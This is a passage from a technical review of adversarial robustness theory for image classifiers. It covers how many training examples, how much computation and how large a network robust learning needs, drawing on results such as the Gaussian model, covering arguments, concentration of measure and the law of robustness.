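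They start by noting that the distance between two classes is a poor guide to how hard they are to separate under attack. Suppose σ = 1 and the attacker may change every coordinate by 6/√d. In one problem, the class centre has 6/√d in every coordinate. In another, it has 6 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Both centres have length 6, and the best clean error in both problems is about one in a billion. But in the first problem the attacker can move the centre to zero, so no classifier beats guessing under attack. In the second, the attacker can barely shrink the only nonzero coordinate, and for d = 3,072 the best robust error is about two in a billion.

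Dan and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by the distance r that remains between the two centres, in units of the noise, after the attacker has moved them as close together as the limit allows. They prove that the excess robust error, meaning the error above the best achievable, is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

Ordinary learning follows the same formula with the original distance in place of r. In both cases the excess error falls as 1/n, but an attack reduces r, which increases the factor multiplying 1/n. For round clouds with σ = 1, centres at distance M from zero and an ℓ2 attack of size ε, the attack multiplies this factor by about e^(εM − ε²/2). With M = 6 and ε = 1 this is about 245, so robust learning needs roughly 245 times as many examples to reach the same excess error as ordinary learning.

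That ratio can be close to 1, polynomial in d or exponential in d, depending on ε and M. The exponential case gives little support to the strongest claim about data, because it requires M to be at least of order √d and εM to be at least of order d. The classes are then so far apart that ordinary learning has an exponentially small excess error, and robust learning needs exponentially many examples only to match this error. Under attack the excess error is still at most of order d/n, so reducing it to 1% takes a number of examples that grows at most linearly with d. The exponent also involves the ambient dimension rather than the intrinsic dimension.

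Dan and colleagues also found that simple averaging may not produce the best classifier under attack, even with unlimited data, because it converges to the best classifier for unaltered examples. For round clouds and ℓ∞ attacks, the best robust classifier moves each coordinate of the centre towards zero by ε and ignores any coordinate smaller than ε, since the attacker can cancel it. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, 49 of them just small enough to cancel, the excess error of averaging levelled off above zero, while a method based on this correction kept improving.

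Some of the extra examples in the Gaussian model do not need labels. A classifier trained on one labelled example is usually right, so it can label the others. According to *Robust Alignment* (2026), closing the gap takes on the order of √d unlabelled examples.

### Classes with a gap between them

Gaussian classes always overlap a little, but classes of photographs, such as cats and trucks, rarely do. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studied classes that some linear classifier separates perfectly even under attack. Schmidt and colleagues had left open whether the gap between the data needed for robust and ordinary learning could be wider than √d when a robust classifier exists. The paper showed that it can in this setting.

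The hard case is when the classes are only just far enough apart. Suppose two groups of points in the plane are separated by a straight corridor exactly 2ε wide. Many lines separate the groups with perfect clean accuracy, but only the line down the middle is robust, and finding it requires examples very close to the corridor's edges. In d dimensions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are distributions of this kind on which its robust error is at least of order d/n. On the same distributions, a standard method that chooses the separating boundary farthest from the training points has a clean error of order 1/n. The ratio of robust to clean error grows in proportion to d, which is faster than √d but still polynomial.

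If the corridor is wider than the attack requires, the dependence on dimension disappears. Suppose some boundary stays at least a distance γ from every attacked point, and let D be the greatest distance between any two attacked points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust error is at most of order D²/(γ²n). The algorithm is a simple form of adversarial training that attacks each training example in turn and, if the attack succeeds, adds the attacked example, multiplied by its label, to the weights.

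For linear classifiers, spare room between the classes can matter more than the number of pixels. Adversarial training also uses data efficiently in this setting, so any proof that it uses data inefficiently needs an assumption beyond high dimension, such as curved class boundaries or too little room between the classes.

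## The covering argument of 2018: data exponential in the intrinsic dimension

Late in 2018, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that their idealised version of adversarial training can need exponentially more examples than a nearest-neighbour classifier, even for two classes that a flat boundary separates by a wide margin. Adversarial training itself copes well with classes separated this way, but the idealised version guarantees correct labels only inside balls around the training images.

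### Sheets, tubes and the decision axis

In their model, each class of images, such as cats or trucks, lies on its own k-dimensional sheet. The points within ε of a sheet form its ε-tube, and a robust classifier must correctly label every point in every class's tube.

This is a stricter standard than low robust error, which a classifier can have even if it fails on some extremely rare pictures.

The decision axis is the set of points that are equally far from two classes and no closer to any other. For two circles in a plane with the same centre and radii of 1 and 3, it is the circle of radius 2. The reach is the shortest distance from any sheet to the decision axis. It is half the separation between the classes, because the midpoint between the two closest images of different classes lies on the axis. If ε is smaller than the reach, the tubes of different classes do not overlap, and the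 decision axis is a perfectly robust boundary. The axis depends on the norm, so the best boundary against ℓ∞ attacks is generally not the best against ℓ2 attacks. The remaining question is how many examples a learner needs to find a robust boundary.

Photographs seem to meet this condition. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the closest one of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 brightness levels out of 255. The reach would be half of that, 27 levels, which is well above the usual limit of 8. The true reach could be smaller, because a finite sample may not include the most similar images of different classes that the source can produce.

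### How close together the training images must be

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's idealised learner is always correct within balls whose radius equals the reach. Outside them, it may give any answer, and the proof assumes the worst case.

The covering argument assumes balls of a larger radius than the ε used in real adversarial training. Finitely many balls of radius ε centered on a flat sheet cannot cover the tube of radius ε around it, because a point at distance ε above the sheet is within ε of only one point on the sheet, the one directly below.

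Suppose the training images form a δ-cover, so that every possible image has a training image within distance δ. The number of images needed then follows from how large δ can be:

1. An attacked image q is within ε of some unaltered image x of its own class.
2. Some training image is within δ of x, so it is within ε + δ of q.
3. The idealised learner labels q correctly if q is inside that training image's ball, which holds whenever ε + δ ≤ reach. The condition is therefore δ ≤ reach − ε.
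4. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels q correctly if every training image of another class is farther away. Those images are at least 2·reach from x, so they are at least 2·reach − ε from q. The condition is ε + δ ≤ 2·reach − ε, or δ ≤ 2(reach − ε).

A nearest-neighbour classifier still works when the gaps between training images are twice as wide, because it extends each label until a training image of another class is closer, whereas a ball stops at the reach even where no other class is near.

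With a reach of 27 levels and ε = 8, the idealised learner needs δ ≤ 19 levels and nearest neighbours need δ ≤ 38. Even for nearest neighbours, the training set would have to include, for every photograph the source can produce, one that differs from it by at most 38 levels in each of its 3,072 numbers. Photographs of two different cats hardly ever match that closely. These conditions guarantee robustness, but a sparser training set would also be enough for some shapes of data.

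### Two parallel planes

To show that the difference can be exponential, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use two flat k-dimensional cubes that face each other at a distance of 2, so the reach is 1. An attack straight off the sheet is at right angles to any movement along it. By Pythagoras, the attacked point is then at most √(ε² + δ²) from a training point, instead of ε + δ. The two conditions become:

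idealised learner: δ ≤ √(1 − ε²)

nearest neighbours: δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

The conditions are also necessary here. If the gaps are wider, some attacked points lie outside every ball, and a badly placed training point on the opposite plane can be the nearest neighbour of an attacked point.

The number of points in a cover grows as (1/δ)^k, so the idealised learner needs more points by a factor of

(2 / √(1 + ε))^k

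This is close to 2^k for very weak attacks and falls towards 2^(k/2) as ε approaches 1. For k = 20, it drops from about a million to about a thousand.

The 2018 paper states that the ratio is always at least 2^(k/2), but this is true only for planes that are large compared with δ. For two squares of side 0.5 and ε = 0.5, one training point at the centre of each square is enough for both methods, so the ratio is 1. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) gives a looser version, in which the ratio grows at least in proportion to 2^(k/2).

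### Counting the points in a unit cube

The ratio compares two methods but does not give the number of examples either one needs. To estimate that number roughly, suppose a class fills a flat k-dimensional cube of side 1 and the learner needs δ = 0.5.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's grid has a spacing of 2δ/√k, which is 1/√k here. That gives √k points along each axis and k^(k/2) in total. The balls of radius 0.5 must together have at least the volume of the cube, which is 1, so a lower limit on their number is 1 divided by the volume of one ball.

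| Intrinsic dimension k | Fewest points that volume allows | Points in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 400 | 100,000 |
| 20 | about 4 × 10^7 | about 10^13 |
| 40 | about 3 × 10^20 | about 10^32 |

The size of the smallest cover is between the two columns, which differ by a factor of 250 at k = 10 and about 250,000 at k = 20. The grid is wasteful because it uses each ball only to cover the small cube that fits inside it. In 20 dimensions, that cube has about 1/250,000 of the ball's volume, and the rest of the ball overlaps its neighbours or sticks out of the unit cube. The volume limit is too low because it is calculated as if balls could fill a cube without overlapping or sticking out.

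Whether CIFAR-10 has enough training images depends on the intrinsic dimension, k. At Pope and colleagues' lowest estimate, k = 13, the volume limit is about 9,000 points, fewer than CIFAR-10 has. At their highest, k = 26, it is about 1.4 × 10^11.

The choice of δ matters just as much. At k = 20, doubling δ to 1 cuts the grid from 10 trillion points to about 10 million, and the volume limit from 40 million points to 39 points. Both numbers depend on the size of δ relative to the sheet, which nobody has measured for photographs. The calculation supports the claim that the number of points in a cover grows at least exponentially with k, but it can't produce a credible number of training images.

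### How much of the tube the balls fill

Another of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's results concerns codimension, the number of directions that lead off the sheet. They compare the volume of balls of radius ε around n training points with the volume of the whole ε-tube. The balls have at most n times the volume of one d-dimensional ball. The tube has at least the volume of the sheet times that of a (d − k)-dimensional ball, since such a ball extends off the sheet at every point. For a two-dimensional sheet of area A, the ratio simplifies to

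share of the tube inside the balls ≤ 2πnε² / (A·d)

With n fixed, the fraction of the tube that the balls fill approaches zero as d grows. For example, when 225 training points lie on a regular grid in a square sheet of side 20 and ε = 1, the balls fill at most 29% of the tube if there are 10 directions off the sheet, and at most 0.7% if there are 500. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that high accuracy inside the balls implies little about accuracy in the tube.

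These percentages exaggerate the problem. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so nearly all of the tube's volume is at almost distance ε from the sheet. Balls of exactly radius ε miss most of this outer layer, but slightly larger balls include it. With 3,249 training points on the same square and 500 directions off the sheet, balls of radius 1 fill at most 10% of the tube, while balls of radius 1.03 fill all of it except a little at the edges. The sampling conditions for the idealised learner use larger balls of this kind, and the number of training points they require depends on k and not on d.

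High codimension may still cause vulnerability in another way. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved that for two-layer networks with ordinary training, a larger gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension does not hurt accuracy on unaltered data but makes the networks more vulnerable to changes that lead off the sheet. Adversarial training supplies some direct information about the correct labels off the sheet, which unaltered training examples cannot do because they all lie on it.

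### Experiments on circles, planes and digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the theory on artificial data whose codimension they could vary. They drew 1,000 random training points from each of two circles, with radii 1 and 3, and placed the circles in spaces of increasing dimension. Small networks with ordinary training became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled nearly all of the same attacked points correctly, but the attacks had been aimed only at the networks.

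Most of the attacks were nearly perpendicular to the circles. In a plane, 88% were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with 11% of random directions. With 500 dimensions perpendicular to the circles, the share was 93%, but nearly all random directions would also be within 10 degrees, so only the results in few dimensions are informative.

They then tried adversarial training on two parallel squares of side 20, with 450 training points in total and ε = 1 in the ℓ2 norm. The test points were at the centres of the grid cells, as far as possible from the training points. Attacks smaller than ε still succeeded against adversarial training, and the attack size needed fell as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors. Larger training sets of 1,682 and 6,498 points helped adversarial training mainly at low codimension, and even with 6,498 points it was less robust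 than nearest neighbours with 450.

This result differs from what the theory predicts for the larger training sets, although it looks like direct confirmation. With 1,682 points, δ is 0.5, so the idealised learner would be robust up to ε = √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, at any codimension. With 6,498 points, it would be robust up to 0.97. The real networks did worse than this at high codimension, so they must have made mistakes inside the balls, where the theory assumes none.

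A weak training attack could explain this. In a low-dimensional version of the same problem, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that the trained network's gradient was almost zero near the data. They had trained with a version of PGD that took steps in proportion to the gradient, so it made little progress. Attacks that ignored the size of the gradient found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The experiment therefore shows that one training procedure failed, but it is poor evidence that too few balls caused the failure.

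On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared nearest neighbours with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When they attacked the network at ε = 0.5, its accuracy fell to 0%, while nearest neighbours still classified 78% of the same altered digits correctly. The network had been trained only for changes of up to 0.3, and up to that size the two methods did about equally well. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that method but not the network. Some of the altered digits had begun to look like the digit that the attack aimed for, so they say that changing the label was arguably correct.

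### A version of adversarial training without balls

If balls are the problem, training on regions of another shape should help. In 2019, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced each ball with a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to one training image than to any other. Nearest-neighbour classifiers divide space in the same way. In practice, the attacker could move an image until it came closer to a training image of another class, so the method needs no value of ε.

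On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the new network kept 76.3% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Much of this difference arose because the older network was trained only on perturbations up to 0.3. Averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, accuracy was 81% for the new method and 67% for the older network, but retraining with the older method at ε = 0.4 raised its average to 76%.

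On CIFAR-10 both methods averaged 29%. The new network was more accurate against large changes and less accurate on unaltered photographs. Changing the shape of the regions therefore brought no overall gain on photographs, which suggests that the balls are not the main obstacle there. (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two gradient attacks, so all of these accuracies may be too high.)

### Networks are often robust outside the balls

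The proof assumes that a trained classifier may be wrong everywhere outside the balls, but real networks do much better. Hardly any CIFAR-10 test photograph is within 8 levels of a training photograph at every pixel, so a network robust only inside the balls would have almost no robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked at which test images resist attack. They measured the distance from each test image to its five closest training images, using the values inside a neural network instead of raw pixels. They attacked the test images that the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 9.7% of these images for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10, and it tended to succeed more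 often on images farther from the training images.

These results contradict the assumption that robustness stops at the edge of a ball around each training image, but they support a milder version in which it fades with distance from the training data. This evidence is only a correlation, and unusual photographs may be both far from the training data and harder to classify for other reasons. The distances also come from a network's internal values, so they do not show how densely training images would have to cover the space of pixels.

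Zhang and colleagues also changed the distance on purpose, by lowering the contrast of MNIST digits by 20%. The network's accuracy on unattacked digits stayed at 98%, but the success rate of attacks at ε = 0.3 rose from 9.7% to 95%. The rate was still 52% when they reduced ε by 20% to match the lower contrast. One likely reason is that the network relied on MNIST's pixels being almost pure black or white, a property that Schmidt and colleagues had already linked to robustness.

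Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training cannot scale to data of high intrinsic dimension, because no practical training set would reach every blind spot. Their experiments show that blind spots exist, but they did not vary the intrinsic dimension or measure how the number of examples needed grows with it. The claim that this number grows exponentially therefore rests on the covering argument.

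### Every image, or most of them

A cover has to include the rarest images the source can produce, but robust accuracy depends only on typical ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves how much data is enough when the target is 99% of the probability. Suppose images are points in a d-dimensional cube of side 1, and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size r. Then with 37·⌈1/r⌉^d random training images, where ⌈1/r⌉ is 1/r rounded up, a nearest-neighbour classifier has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against changes of size r/2.

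The proof divides the cube into ⌈1/r⌉^d boxes with sides of at most r. If a test image shares a box with a training image, the two are close enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to label the test image correctly even under attack. Some boxes may be so improbable that no training image falls in them, but few test images will either. For m boxes and n random training images, the expected probability of a test image landing in a box with no training images is at most about m/(2.718·n), which is just under 1% when n is 37m.

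This count is still exponential, and unavoidably so if the images are spread evenly over the boxes. With 10 trillion equally likely boxes, 50,000 training images would reach at most one box in 200 million. Real photographs are probably spread very unevenly, because some scenes and poses are far more common than others. If half of all photographs fell into 10,000 boxes and the other half were scattered over trillions, then by the same formula 50,000 training images would on average be enough for at least 42% of new photographs. A data source can therefore need a very large cover and still allow moderate robust accuracy with an ordinary training set.

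Because some boxes are much rarer than others, the last few percentage points take the most data. Going from 42% to 99% in this example would require covering nearly all of the rare boxes. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where researchers reached moderate robustness early but not high robustness, though many other explanations fit them too.

### Whether every method needs exponentially many examples

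Nearest neighbours need fewer points than the idealised learner, but still exponentially many. By the volume limit, guaranteed robustness for two parallel 20-dimensional cubes of side 10 and ε = 0.5 takes at least 4 × 10^18 training points on each cube. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that nearest neighbours and some similar methods converge to the best robust classifier when the classes are well separated, but only as the number of examples grows without limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists for separated classes. Their classifier compares distances to the complete classes, so nearest neighbours match it only with unlimited data.

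A linear classifier can solve the parallel-cubes problem with very little data. If its flat boundary is placed as far as possible from the training points, it will lie exactly halfway between the cubes once the two sets of points, viewed from straight above, are too mixed for any flat boundary to separate. In 20 dimensions, 100 random points in total are almost always enough, and the classifier is then robust at every ε below 1. This works because the classifier is limited to flat boundaries and a flat boundary is correct here, whereas the nearest-neighbour method relies only on nearby points having the same label.

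The example therefore supports only the claim that one idealised form of adversarial training is wasteful. A proof that robustness itself needs exponentially many examples would have to cover every possible learner and use data for which no simple assumption like flatness is available.

Prach and Lampert constructed such a case. Each example has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are randomly +1 or −1, so they pick out one of the 2^(d−1) corners of a cube. Each corner has a label chosen by a coin toss, and the last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. Ordinary learning is trivial because the sign of the last coordinate always gives the correct label. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a tiny change, and the label can then be predicted only from the corner. The labels of corners in the training data give no information about the others, so predictions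 for unseen corners are no better than chance. With 50,000 examples and d = 23, no learner has an average robust accuracy above 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

This is a real exponential gap between robust and ordinary learning. But the exponent is the ambient dimension d, and the data consists of isolated points rather than a sheet of low intrinsic dimension. The result also requires labels with no pattern across the large coordinates. Photographs do have such patterns, because otherwise adversarial training would fail on new ones.

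CIFAR-10 does share the other half of the construction, small features that predict the label. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variation. A network with ordinary training still classified about 85% of test images correctly. They also built a version that kept only the 16 strongest directions and those beyond the 512th. Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy on it, but robust training reached only 35%, for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255. Small features can therefore make ordinary learning much easier than robust learning on real images, as they do in the construction. The experiment used a fixed set of images, so it doesn't show whether the number needed for robustness grows exponentially.

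## Whether the obstacle is data, computation or network size, 2018 to 2026

A shortage of training images is one possible reason for low robust accuracy, but more images would help only if data is the obstacle. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data is sufficient but the computation is infeasible, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Later work added a fifth, that a robust classifier is too complicated for a network of practical size.

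### Why small errors can be close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell which of two 500-dimensional spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million random points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

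The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in 500 dimensions a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and its errors fill a cap, the region where one coordinate exceeds some threshold. For the cap to hold 1% of the points, the threshold must be about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10. Most points have a value near zero in that coordinate, so they are about 0.10 from an error. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other error region of the same size has a larger average distance from the points on the sphere. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

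In some high-dimensional spaces, any region with a noticeable share of the probability is close to nearly everything else, a property mathematicians call concentration of measure. The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre and puts its boundary at 1.15 makes none, and it resists every change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose units square their inputs, which suits this problem. After training on a million points, it still had adversarial examples, although it made no errors on 20 million test points. It learned a perfect boundary when given a constant supply of new points, so more data solved the problem in this case.

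Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images, treated as points in the cube of all pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly over all of it. If a classifier gives the class at most half of the cube, then a random image of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

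1 − U · Q( √(2π) · ε )

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and every classifier fails under attack on at least 79% of one class's images at ε = 0.5 and 99% at ε = 1, regardless of the number of pixels.

The same formula holds for ℓ∞ attacks but guarantees much less, only 6% at ε = 8/255. This guarantee is nearly exact, because if the class depended only on whether the first pixel value was above one half, an attacker could change the class only of images whose first value was within 8/255 of one half, about 6% of them.

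The guarantee also requires each class to be spread out. At ε = 0.5 it disappears once U reaches 10, which happens if a class occupies a tenth of the cube's volume or less. Photographs occupy far less. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were confined to 99% of its range, the images would fit in less than a ten-trillionth of the cube. If they lay exactly on a low-dimensional sheet, the density would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

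Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to separate the number of pixels from the complexity of the images. Replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies quadruples the ambient dimension but adds no new kinds of digit. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, apart from doubling the ℓ2 scale, and adversarially trained networks behaved the same way. A CIFAR-10 network was much easier to attack than one for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, although the images have nearly the same ambient dimension. This fits the idea that intrinsic dimension matters more than ambient dimension, but it compares only two datasets, which also differ in other ways, such as MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels.

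### Measuring concentration on real images

A classifier with a 1% error rate is most robust if its errors fall in a region that has few other images nearby. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such regions in real datasets. They considered only simple shapes, because a finite sample cannot support a search over every possible region. For ℓ∞ attacks, each region was everything outside a collection of boxes. They proved that their estimate of the limit on robustness converges to the true value if the number of images and the number of boxes both grow at suitable rates.

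In most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust networks of the time had robust error far above this limit. Gilmer and colleagues had already noticed such a gap on MNIST. They found a region containing 1% of the digits at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest, while the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of 1.3. In 2021, Prescott and colleagues estimated the limit more accurately with regions on one side of a flat boundary. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), their results strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of image classifiers.

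These measurements rule out concentration as the main explanation, but they do not show that anyone can train a classifier whose errors fall in the favourable region. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that finding such a classifier might be infeasible.

### Classes that are far enough apart

Yang and colleagues provided more direct evidence that robust classifiers exist by measuring how far apart the classes are. They found the closest pairs of images from different classes in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

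| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, one test and one training image | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

A ratio above 1 means that the ε-balls around images of different classes do not overlap. The ratio is well above 1 except on SVHN, where Yang and colleagues first had to remove three examples, involving a duplicate image with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. They also removed a few duplicates and noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. The MNIST ratio depends on the choice of ε and falls to 1.2 at ε = 0.3, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used.

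Separation makes it possible to write down a robust classifier. Suppose every image of class A is at least 2r from every image of class B, and define

f(x) = [ dist(x, B) − dist(x, A) ] / 2r

Here dist(x, A) is the distance from x to the closest possible image of class A. The classifier outputs A when f is positive and B when it is negative.

1. An unaltered image of class A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from B, so f is at least 1.
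2. Moving an image by ε changes its distance to either class by at most ε, by the triangle inequality.
3. The attack therefore changes f by at most 2ε/2r = ε/r.
4. If ε is less than r, f stays positive and the answer stays correct. The same reasoning works for class B with the signs reversed.

The third step also shows that f is smooth, in the sense that its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it, is at most 1/r. For CIFAR-10, r is 27 brightness levels, so an attack of 8 levels cannot lower f from 1 to below 0.70.

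This classifier requires the distance to every possible image in each class, so it proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to learn one from 50,000 photographs. The distances were also measured on finite samples, which could miss pairs of nearly identical images with different labels. Yang and colleagues reply that such pairs, if they exist, must be rare enough not to appear in the test sets.

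They then tested whether dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation, could help without more images. On SVHN, it raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 54.2% to 57.9% and reduced the robust generalization gap from 25.7 to 6.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed near 43% and the gap was still 44 points. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output within the ball, improved from 48.6% to 52.3%. The training method therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but most of it remained on CIFAR-10 even with dropout.

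### Enough data, but too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues argue that if a robust classifier exists, fairly few examples are usually enough to identify it. Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is perfectly robust. The learner discards every candidate that fails under attack on any training example and keeps one of the rest.

A candidate with a robust error of 10% or more survives n random examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. With N candidates, the probability that any bad one survives is at most N × 0.9ⁿ. This is below 1% when

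n ≥ ( ln N + ln 100 ) / 0.105

The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2^3,072 candidates, about 10^925, the formula gives roughly 20,000 examples, fewer than CIFAR-10 contains. Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version in which the best candidate may have some robust error. They extend the result to infinite families of data sources by covering each family with a finite number of representatives. This works, for instance, when a neural network of limited size can approximate each source.

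The argument assumes that the learner knows the list in advance and that the list is at most exponentially long. Prach and Lampert's construction violates the second assumption. Its examples lie at 2^(d−1) corners, each labelled by a coin toss, so there are 2^(2^(d−1)) possible labellings. For d = 23, the logarithm of that number is about 2.9 million, and the formula requires nearly 28 million examples. The construction needs exponentially many examples because the number of possible labellings is doubly exponential. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the hard cases amount to only about 2^d possible sources, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Whether photographs have a doubly exponential number of possible labellings depends on how regular their labels are, which neither construction measures.

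No computer could check 10^925 candidates one by one, and Bubeck and colleagues built a problem that may have no practical shortcut. They start with Gaussian noise in d dimensions and choose a random flat subspace. Within that subspace, the two classes have well-separated distributions, but many of their averages, including averages of squares and higher powers, match those of a Gaussian. A simple linear classifier can tell the classes apart on unaltered data, but it is not robust. A robust classifier has to find the hidden subspace.

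The hardness theorem covers statistical query algorithms, which learn by requesting averages over the data source and receiving slightly inaccurate answers. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, fits this description because it averages gradients over examples. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to become robust even to small changes in this problem, although a polynomial number of examples contains enough information for robustness to large ones. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs another problem that is hard for every efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption. A robust classifier exists for that problem and can tolerate changes about as large as the examples themselves.

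Computation may still be the obstacle even though real networks reach near-perfect robust accuracy on training images. A network may easily find a rule that fits those images under attack, while a rule that also works on new images remains hard to find. But the evidence that computation is the obstacle comes from artificial problems designed so that efficient algorithms cannot find their structure. Nobody has shown that the structure of photographs is similarly hard to find.

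### Networks that are too small

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, asked how large a network must be to represent a robust classifier. They studied networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise.

A network needs relatively few parameters to fit a training set robustly. If two classes are at least 2r apart and ε is below r/2, a network with about N·d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can classify N training points correctly under every allowed attack. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, N·d is about 154 million. Li and colleagues also prove that some datasets need at least on the order of √(N·d) parameters.

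Robustness on new data can require exponentially more, even when a flat boundary separates the unaltered classes. For ℓ∞ attacks, the proof runs as follows:

1. Choose K evenly spaced values for each of the first d − 1 coordinates, with gaps of at least 2r. This gives K^(d−1) grid points.
2. Give each grid point an arbitrary label. Set its last coordinate slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below for the other. Without an attacker, the last coordinate alone reveals the label.
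3. An attacker can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2. A robust classifier must therefore label the grid points correctly from their other coordinates.
4. If networks of a certain size can do this for every possible labelling, they must have a VC dimension of at least K^(d−1). (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way.) If a robust error of 10% is allowed, a counting argument still gives at least 0.05·K^(d−1).
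5. The VC dimension of these networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the number of parameters must grow exponentially with d.

Prach and Lampert later combined arbitrary labels with a tiny helpful coordinate in the same way to prove their lower bound on data. Li and colleagues' bound holds for every c below 1 when the attacker's limit is ε = c·r, because the helpful coordinate can be arbitrarily small. Their bound is a worst-case result, meaning that at least one possible labelling needs a huge network, but the labels of photographs may be much simpler.

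For data on a k-dimensional sheet, Li and colleagues prove that a number of parameters roughly exponential in k is sufficient, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. This upper bound only counts attacked images that remain on the sheet, while real attacks usually leave it. Their lower bound for sheets is of order

( 2r·√(d/k) )^(−k/2)

The lower bound on the number of parameters grows exponentially with k only if 2r·√(d/k) is less than 1. For CIFAR-10, with 2r = 0.212 and Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of k = 26, this quantity is about 2.3. The bound raises it to the power −13, which gives far less than one parameter, so the bound does not restrict the size of networks for CIFAR-10. The same is true at their lowest estimate, k = 13.

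Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy on test images is low because practical networks have limited expressive power, rather than because of the training algorithm. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence against this. They constructed networks with high clean and robust accuracy on some of their datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers. These examples do not show whether a network of the same size could be robust on every photograph the source might produce.

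### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns the size a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. As Li and colleagues state it, a model with p parameters that fits N examples in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√( N·d / p )

The law assumes that the data has a concentration property like that of the sphere. With as many parameters as examples, the constant is at least about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Reducing it to about 1 takes around N·d parameters, the same number that Li and colleagues found sufficient for robust fitting.

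The Lipschitz constant is an imperfect measure of robust accuracy. A function can resist attacks on every photograph and still have a large Lipschitz constant because it is very steep in a region where no photographs occur. The law also concerns how a model fits its training examples, and Bubeck and Sellke left its connection to robustness on new data as an open problem.

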